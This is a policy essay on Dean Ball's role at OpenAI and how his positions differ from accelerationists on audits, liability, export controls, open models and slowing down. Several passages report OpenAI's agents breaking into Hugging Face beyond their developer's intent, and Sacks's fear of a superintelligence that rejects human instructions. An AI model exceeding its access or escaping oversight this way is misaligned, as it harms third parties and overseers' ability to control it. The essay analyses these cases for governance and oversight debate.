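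He also offered a more hopeful picture, in which people use AI to ask bolder questions and each becomes "a man expanded". The Salient complains that this vision is only about knowledge and has no place for virtue. Even a more knowledgeable manager would still slow down the company in Ball's example.

Agreements are hardest to keep in the situation the lecture describes, where a company that keeps people in charge loses business to a rival that doesn't. Every company therefore has a reason to break the agreement first. OpenAI's internal rules have the same weakness because they bind only OpenAI. If Ball is right about competition, he needs rivals to accept similar rules, and probably a law to enforce them.

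### The conflict of interest

The Revolving Door Project published its profile of Ball on 5 August in a series called "AI Villains and the Trump Administration". Ball started work at OpenAI less than eleven months after he left the White House, and worked at a think tank in between. The objection to this career path applies whether or not he broke any rule, because an official who hopes to work for an industry has a reason to treat it gently, and a company that hires him gets his reputation and contacts. Ball's contacts are of mixed value. Some officials now belittle his part in the Action Plan, and he says that some people in the administration hate him but that he talks to others almost every day.

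His first public controversy in the job came within weeks, just after two Chinese companies released strong open models. As Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* reports, Ball wrote on X that a world dominated by such models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good. He called this a "dystopian hellscape". He also argued that nobody could finance frontier AI if everyone used models they mostly didn't pay for, and said he expected the administration to act to reduce their use.

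OpenAI sells access to its models and was preparing to list its shares, so it would benefit if the government made cheap competitors harder to use. Some analysts told Mint that OpenAI and Anthropic simply wanted to eliminate the competition. Ball later said he was not asking the government to discourage Chinese AI, and both he and OpenAI said he had not been stating company policy. OpenAI has also released open models of its own.

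It is hard to tell whether the job changed Ball's opinion. He had entered AI policy to defend open models. In June, after accepting the job at OpenAI but before starting it, he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was still a "spiritual supporter" of them but that "the economics and the national security realities are pretty rough". His September post is equally hard to interpret because it appeared in the same week that Sam Altman told staff he was open to slowing down. Ball may have persuaded Altman, followed him or reached the same view independently.

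Ball's main answer to the objection is editorial independence. Nobody at OpenAI may approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or the book he plans to publish in 2027, and he can disagree in public with the company and its leaders. He says he would not have taken the job otherwise. There are exceptions for lawsuits, future products and other confidential plans. He also intends to match his tone to his new role, as he did in the White House, but says he will make those decisions himself.

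This protection from censorship has some value. But he also says he took the job because he and OpenAI's leaders share many objectives, so the company had little need to censor him. More importantly, the exceptions may cover much of what he joined the company to learn. If he finds out that OpenAI is using an unreleased model carelessly, he may have to keep that confidential, and his readers would get his general opinions about internal governance without the facts that might change their own.

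The company's political ties raise a related problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Ball, who considers Bores a friend, said that rich donors often have surprisingly little control over the political groups they create. That may be true, but donors can still stop giving money.

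### When he would resign

Before joining the White House, Ball wrote himself a letter describing his beliefs and the red flags that would make him leave. He says he would have resigned over the government's treatment of Anthropic if he had still been there. In June he was considering writing another letter before starting at OpenAI, and he gave two examples of what might make him leave the company.

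One risk is that OpenAI might compromise too easily with the government, giving up its independence to end the pressure and keep business going. The other is that Ball's team might be for show, writing thoughtful papers that have no influence on the company. He doesn't expect to win every argument. In ordinary disagreements he would carry out a decision he had opposed, as he has many times in his career.

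These conditions are sincere, but they give the public little protection. The first concerns what the government might do to OpenAI and doesn't cover the company's own conduct toward everyone else. Only people inside the company can judge whether the second has happened. Neither specifies a safety decision, such as letting a model that failed a test work on its successor. If Ball did write the second letter, publishing even part of it would help outsiders hold him to it.

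### What would bind a company when it is costly

Ball also sits on OpenAI's MAC, a mission advisory council or committee (he couldn't remember which). Its members include researchers and policy staff, and they make decisions about policy and some internal governance questions. He did not say whether it can block the chief executive's actions.

Ball was frank about how weak internal plans can be. He described the feeling inside the laboratories as "we're, like, not quite sure that we really have a plan", with doubts about whether they would follow it. He thinks part of his job is to make people believe that OpenAI will keep to its plan. He also agrees with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, that companies should make serious plans but avoid rigid commitments when so much is uncertain. This is reasonable while a plan is easy to follow, but once following it requires real sacrifices,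 its flexibility gives managers an easy excuse to change it.

OpenAI has made at least one firm promise. Its safety framework says that if it develops a model with "Critical" capabilities, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The definition covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After OpenAI's models exploited such a flaw in the Hugging Face attack, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that OpenAI did not answer when the publication asked whether the promise now applied. OpenAI did tell Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review.

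The company did slow down afterwards. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on its hacking abilities. OpenAI may well have kept its promise and accepted a delay to do so. But OpenAI had also written the standard, and it decided when a model had reached that standard and which safeguards were good enough.

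Ball has argued since SB 1047 that officials follow their incentives, and the same is true of managers. A law can change those incentives by making a company's promises enforceable. SB 53 does this for published frameworks, but its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. Managers may worry more about employees who are willing to resign or report a violation, as long as those employees know the company has broken its word.

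Outsiders can check internal decisions if a company lets them in. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment. However, they had agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could redact their report. They said OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions.

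That was an investigation of one known incident. To check internal governance in general, an auditor would need to see records that the company made at the time:

- when staff began to use each model, and which computers, code and outside systems it could reach;
- which test results the company had on that date;
- which of its own thresholds it applied, any exception it made and who approved it;
- what objections safety staff raised, and what answer they got.

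The auditor would also need the power to choose the questions and to start work before anything had gone wrong. Most of these records could stay confidential, since they would reveal much about how the company builds its models. The dates and exceptions are much less sensitive, and a company could publish them a few months after releasing a model. OpenAI could also publish what its mission committee has the power to decide and how often its executives overrule it.

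## Where these positions part from accelerationism

Dean Ball wants Congress to make safety audits compulsory. He works for OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million in 2026 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns for lighter AI rules. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, is another large backer of Leading the Future. Ball and Andreessen agree about much of what is wrong with American government, but they disagree about what advanced AI might do and who should be watching it.

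### The accelerationist case

The best-known statement of accelerationism, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), argues that lasting growth can come only from technology, because populations may already be shrinking and natural resources are limited. In Andreessen's account, markets turn inventions into cheaper goods, which frees money and people for the next invention, and he wants this spiral to continue forever. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that could have been prevented by AI that was never built "a form of murder".

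Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. One of these ideas is the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a new technology. He blames it for holding back nuclear power. As 404 Media pointed out, he also links to two anonymous leaders of effective accelerationism, an online movement whose founders argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours life and intelligence that capture more and more energy.

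David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until May 2026, focuses more on regulators than on claims about the universe. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Leading the Future sounds milder than either man. In its launch release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group said it aimed to be the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". Fortune (2025) reported that the group started with $100 million and that its backers had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. By May 2026, its stated main goal was to elect candidates from both parties who favour federal AI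 policy over a state-by-state approach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that it did not oppose state laws and had supported New York's RAISE Act. Yet the group spent $8 million helping to defeat Alex Bores, the act's architect, in a Democratic primary for Congress.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores contest. Public First favours stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After the primary, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

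The safety side had probably spent more by the end. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled, but many of them were running in safe seats. The group also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, but he still came out in favour of state AI regulation. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help.

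### What both camps want

Both camps oppose licensing. Hammond rejected an FDA-style system for AI in 2023, and Sacks cites the FDA as a warning. Both camps also want more energy and faster building. Andreessen regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear plants that Richard Nixon proposed, and the Institute for Progress campaigns for quicker grid connections. Andreessen lists "vetocracy" among his enemies, by which he means roughly the many vetoes that Hammond complained about in San Francisco.

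They also share Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered across society. Andreessen warns that "centralization will starve you to death". Ball is gentler in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He describes society as an "information processing system" whose members are working out how to handle each new AI capability, and he thinks policy becomes brittle if a small group of officials makes the decisions instead.

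Nearly everyone worries about China. Hammond ranks keeping the American and Western lead above his other proposals, and Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that if American companies paused, the Chinese would "race ahead". This agreement doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about AI catastrophe, so the coalition behind the Action Plan could hold together until dangerous models arrived.

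### Whether catastrophe is a live possibility

Andreessen lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "risk management" among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. Ball thinks there is a low but nonzero chance that AI will turn against humanity, and he also takes deliberate misuse seriously. Hammond fears that AI could wreck the institutions people would need to handle a superintelligence.

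Sacks is closer to Ball than to Andreessen on this. In a May 2025 podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called superintelligence beyond human control a legitimate worry, but said that people were hyping such fears to a level "there's simply no evidence for". That claim became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it showed that a leading company could lose track of what its own models were doing. Sacks's September 2026 statement to CBS News that "these risks can be managed" is more defensible. Ball and the Institute for Progress could accept it too, but they want someone outside the company to check.

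Andreessen's argument about murder counts only one kind of death. Suppose, with invented figures, that new AI would prevent 10,000 deaths a month, so a month's delay costs 10,000 lives. Suppose also that testers can use the month to reduce the chance of an accident that would kill 10 million people. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

reduction in the chance of the accident × 10 million > 10,000

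which means a reduction of more than 0.1 percentage points. Andreessen has to assume that the real reduction is smaller than this threshold. But the same sum gives him a good reply to badly designed rules, because a month spent on paperwork that makes nobody safer costs lives for nothing.

### Whether markets will supply enough safety

Andreessen writes that "the market naturally disciplines," because a seller who loses his customers must learn or leave the market. This works well when the buyer suffers from the bad product, but poorly when an AI model helps a customer attack a stranger, since the customer got what he wanted.

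Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create as proof that innovation mostly benefits other people. But innovation can also harm other people, and a company has little financial reason to prevent damage it will never pay for. Hayek's argument is also limited here, because prices carry information about supply and demand but don't show outsiders what an unreleased model can do. A duty to publish test results spreads that knowledge more widely, which an admirer of Hayek should want.

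Sacks's answer to the problem of strangers is to let them sue. In a post of 13 September 2026, quoted at length in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he says that the market and legal liability already punish companies for unsafe models. This puts him at odds with Ball, who has spent years trying to limit developers' liability for what their customers do. An accelerationist could therefore support more liability for developers than Ball does.

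Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen product liability, with strict rules due to start on 9 December 2026. Strict liability can be much harsher than anything in SB 53, but it applies only after harm has occurred.

### Whether government needs its own testers

In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal to regulate AI through a body like FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. He attributed the idea to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Freedom Bunker, he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval and that China would win.

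The comparison fits some proposals much better than others. Amodei had suggested in June that the authorities should be able to block a model that fails a test, which would create a queue. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, the federal testing office, to have 184 employees, but doesn't ask for CAISI to have the power to stop a release. Ball's private auditors would inspect companies once a year, so no model would have to wait for them.

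Sacks can't object to all government expertise, because he signed the Action Plan, which gave CAISI much of its testing work. But he and Ball both opposed the 2026 order on testing new models. Sacks objects mainly to delay, while Ball objects to rules that nobody outside government can read.

### What should replace state laws

Leading the Future says it wants a national framework. Ball wants one too, but he has said what should be in it, including transparency duties and compulsory audits for frontier developers. Vlasto told Axios that the group's candidates would pass a "strong and smart" framework that creates jobs and wins the race. That description would fit almost any set of rules, including a minimal one.

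The group may not be able to avoid the details for long. After the election, its spokesman said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". NDTV Profit notes that this threshold makes it easy for well-funded opponents to block a bill. But blocking a bill leaves the state laws in force, so accelerationists who want a single set of national rules need votes from people who want those rules to include safety duties. The trade that Ball proposed in 2025 is still the obvious way to get those votes.

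### Chips and open models

Export controls divide the two camps more sharply. In May 2026, Ball and Ben Buchanan asked the government to tighten controls on advanced chips. Hammond and the Institute for Progress also support controls. Sacks defended withdrawing the Biden administration's limits. The usual argument for selling chips abroad is that foreign customers will otherwise build on Chinese hardware and stay with it.

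China's behaviour weakens this argument. Washington eased its controls, but the Chinese government restricted purchases of American chips, which surprised Ball, according to The Cognitive Revolution. By limiting its companies' purchases, the government is trying to avoid the dependence that the sales were supposed to create. The argument is stronger for friendly countries with no serious chip industry.

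Ball does not want to cut those countries off from American models either. He complained that officials had imposed the June controls on Anthropic's models with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had already told him they feared that the Americans would switch off their AI during a dispute. Many accelerationists would agree with him, since a country that expects to be cut off has a good reason to choose a Chinese model.

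Andreessen wrote in a June 2023 essay that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Hammond called open models an essential check on monopoly that same year, but he didn't want companies to release the most powerful ones as soon as training ended. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, call the open-science aims of a letter led by the chipmaker Nvidia "a valuable goal". They add that developers disclose very little about how they build either open or closed models.

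Ball now distinguishes between two kinds of open model. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he expects open models that do office work and write code to lag behind for some time, but he is more hopeful about those that control machines. He argues that a lawnmower company will never train its own frontier robotics model, so a free one would let it build a clever lawnmower. He can't imagine such models raising the same security concerns. The distinction is useful for regulators, though it may not last if the machines become much more capable.

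### Whether to slow down

Andreessen opposes any slowdown because he believes delaying AI's benefits would cause deaths. Sacks, by contrast, told Amodei through CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." In the September post, he said companies may slow down whenever they like, but government should not give them an antitrust waiver or an approval regime in return.

This is a fair challenge to a company that warns of disaster while training its next model. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 also show that a company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals. But a company that stopped alone for a year could lose its lead to a less careful rival. Sacks says that developers who can't make their products safe should step aside for people who can. However, the careful developers may be the first to leave, which would leave the field to the most confident ones.

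Ball suggested an antitrust no-action letter, which is close to what Sacks refuses to allow, and by September Ball was calling for an end to the race. The Institute for Progress takes a position between the two, since it wants to prepare for a slowdown without yet deciding on one. Its plan to shift computing power towards existing AI partly answers Andreessen, because patients could still benefit from today's models.

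### Whether AI may replace people

Andreessen writes that "all the machines work for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. Some effective accelerationists don't share this loyalty to humans. The movement's founding notes say that it has no particular allegiance to biological life, so its supporters can regard a future run by machines as a success.

In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, Sacks says he fears that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, "free to reject the instructions of humans", which he calls "a recipe for Frankenstein". Ball also wants people to stay in charge, but he would rather give AI systems good character than train them mainly to obey. Sacks, the accelerationist, is more cautious than Ball about independent machines. Each has a reason for his position, because an obedient model will serve a tyrant and a model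 with its own values may refuse a legitimate order.

Ball and Andreessen disagree about whether people will stay in charge if nobody acts to ensure it. Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others. He says that in a free market it "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". But the principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If machines are plentiful and one can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, nobody will pay a person much more than that for it. Ball fears the market competition that gives Andreessen confidence, and in his Harvard lecture he described companies in which human managers only get in the way.

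### The positions side by side

"None found" marks a question on which the writer or group has no clear stated position. The last column combines people who sometimes disagree.

| Question | Hammond | Ball | Institute for Progress | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause a catastrophe? | Yes, and it could wreck governments first | Yes, though he thinks a rogue AI unlikely | Possibly; the evidence can't show how likely | Andreessen: no. Sacks: a legitimate worry, but exaggerated |
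| Will markets supply enough safety? | No; frontier laboratories need oversight | No; require independent audits | No; government should prepare | Yes; Sacks adds liability |
| Should government have its own testers? | Yes, in a large safety project | Yes, but private auditors should do much of the work | Yes, with 184 employees at CAISI | Sacks opposes required approval |
| What should replace state AI laws? | Federal oversight | Federal transparency and audits | None found | A light national framework |
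| Should the US control chip exports? | Yes | Yes, more tightly | Yes, more tightly | Sacks favoured looser limits. Andreessen: none found |
| Should developers publish model weights? | Often, but not the most powerful ones immediately | Sympathetic, with growing doubts | Supports open science; nothing more specific found | Andreessen: no barriers. Sacks: none found |
| Should AI development slow down? | Opposed a pause in 2023; none found on the 2026 letter | End the race; allow narrow agreements | Prepare, but don't slow down yet | Andreessen: no. Sacks: only if companies choose to |
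| May AI replace people? | None found, though he denies that a unified superintelligence is inevitable | No | None found | Andreessen and Sacks: no. Some effective accelerationists: yes |

### Hammond and Ball on the state

Hammond and Ball differ more than they appear to in the table. Hammond mostly fears a government too weak to cope, so he is willing to build a large safety project, rebuild the bureaucracy around AI and accept some kind of surveillance state as probably inevitable. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever was president.

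Ball hopes that spreading AI widely will protect its developers from the state. "I want all the capitalists on the side of AI," he said. If every bank and university depends on the technology, many powerful people will object when officials try to seize it. He admits that the government could use the Defense Production Act to commandeer computing power, but he doesn't expect it to.

Anthropic's experience only modestly supports this hope. Fable's many users could not prevent the June order, though their complaints may have helped to end it. But a bank that wants reliable AI may not care who owns the data centre. Hammond's preference for early, deliberate rules about what the state may do with AI looks sounder, provided someone writes them before the new systems are in place.

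The Institute for Progress is closer to Hammond on government expertise and to Ball on new government powers, which it tries hard to limit. It also differs from both men in tone, since its work includes budgets and neither "AI and Leviathan" nor "Clawed" does.

### Buterin, Thierer and Chilson

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, answered Andreessen six weeks after the manifesto in an essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does real harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become more capable than people and take over from them. He proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves. His examples include clean indoor air, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

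This is very close to Hammond's lead-lined walls and the institute's resilience plans. But the "d" also stands for decentralized, and Buterin prefers defences that don't depend on a central authority watching everyone, a principle Hammond lacked. It gives a d/acc supporter a reason to choose an air filter over a log of every passenger.

Buterin's emergency plan, however, is tougher than anything the Institute for Progress recommends. The institute would only move computing power from one use to another. In a follow-up essay of January 2025, Buterin first suggested liability rules. If those proved too weak, he would consider giving the world a way to cut the computing power available for AI by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He is an accelerationist about defence, but as a last resort he could support a much harsher slowdown than Ball or Hammond has proposed.

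On the other side of the group, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute are market liberals who think existing law can deal with most harms from AI. Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new things until someone shows a serious harm. In 2024 he proposed a federal "learning period" in which governments would hold off on new AI rules, an idea that helped lead to the moratorium. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, wants legislators to identify a harm that current law misses before they write a new one. Their case doesn't depend on Andreessen's belief that machines will always serve us, because they can argue that premature rules do harm. Ball made much the same argument in early 2024.

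The columnist Sam Raus gives a recent version of the argument. If an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, he says, government should enforce existing laws, and "narrowly-tailored rules can fill in the gaps". He discusses the attack on Hugging Face and recommends giving businesses and individuals better access to defensive technology.

But that attack is a hard case for existing law. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and OpenAI apparently didn't intend its agents to do so. Hugging Face might still sue for damages, but the next victim needs to know how the agents got out, and a lawsuit may not reveal that for years, or ever if the companies settle. An incident-reporting duty that covered such attacks would be one of the narrow gap-filling rules that Raus accepts, so this position may be closer to Ball's than it looks.

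### Whether narrow rules grow into broad ones

The best accelerationist argument is that a narrow rule will expand after it passes. A government that starts by asking for a safety plan will later want to approve it, and an office that tests a few models will want to test all of them. Large companies may encourage this because they can afford to comply with the rules and their challengers can't.

Andreessen used Prohibition to explain the mechanism in his June 2023 essay for a16z, his venture firm. Sincere Baptists wanted to ban alcohol, and bootleggers profited from the ban. He thinks the same thing happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to restrain the big banks and Congress passed a law that left those banks bigger than before. In his view, reformers can't prevent this by being sincere or right.

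Ball gave similar warnings about both SB 1047 and the June 2026 testing order, so the charge needs an answer from within the group.

Individual measures have tended to become weaker. SB 1047, SB 813 and AB 1405 all lost some of their strictest provisions in California's legislature. The federal disclosure rule that Hammond had praised ended after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Companies lobby hard against bills while legislatures are considering them, and legislators often make concessions.

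However, the duties have grown from one law to the next, so anyone who warned in 2025 that a disclosure law would soon lead to more requirements was right. Illinois made audits compulsory less than ten months after SB 53, which did not require them, became law. The draft Great American AI Act would go further. Ball's own proposals moved from voluntary to compulsory auditing in little more than a year.

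Yet these laws added requirements without covering more companies. Illinois kept California's definition of a large frontier developer, so its audit requirement does not apply to smaller companies. This counts against the bootlegger story, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law even though its main costs fall on companies like them. Startups face hundreds of other state AI laws, but those did not develop from rules about catastrophic risk.

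The models also changed between the two laws, most obviously when Mythos arrived. A rule that expands because the danger has grown is working as it should. To show that rules only ever tighten, whatever the danger, an accelerationist would need a case in which the danger receded and the rules stayed. There is no such case in AI yet, though airport security comes close to being one in another field.

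Blocking AI laws would not remove the threat of broad restrictions either, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

A lower revenue threshold and a law that lets an auditor forbid a release would each make the accelerationists' charge much stronger. The lower threshold could come quickly, because SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. Ball's allies could oppose both changes now, before anybody proposes them in the weeks after an accident.
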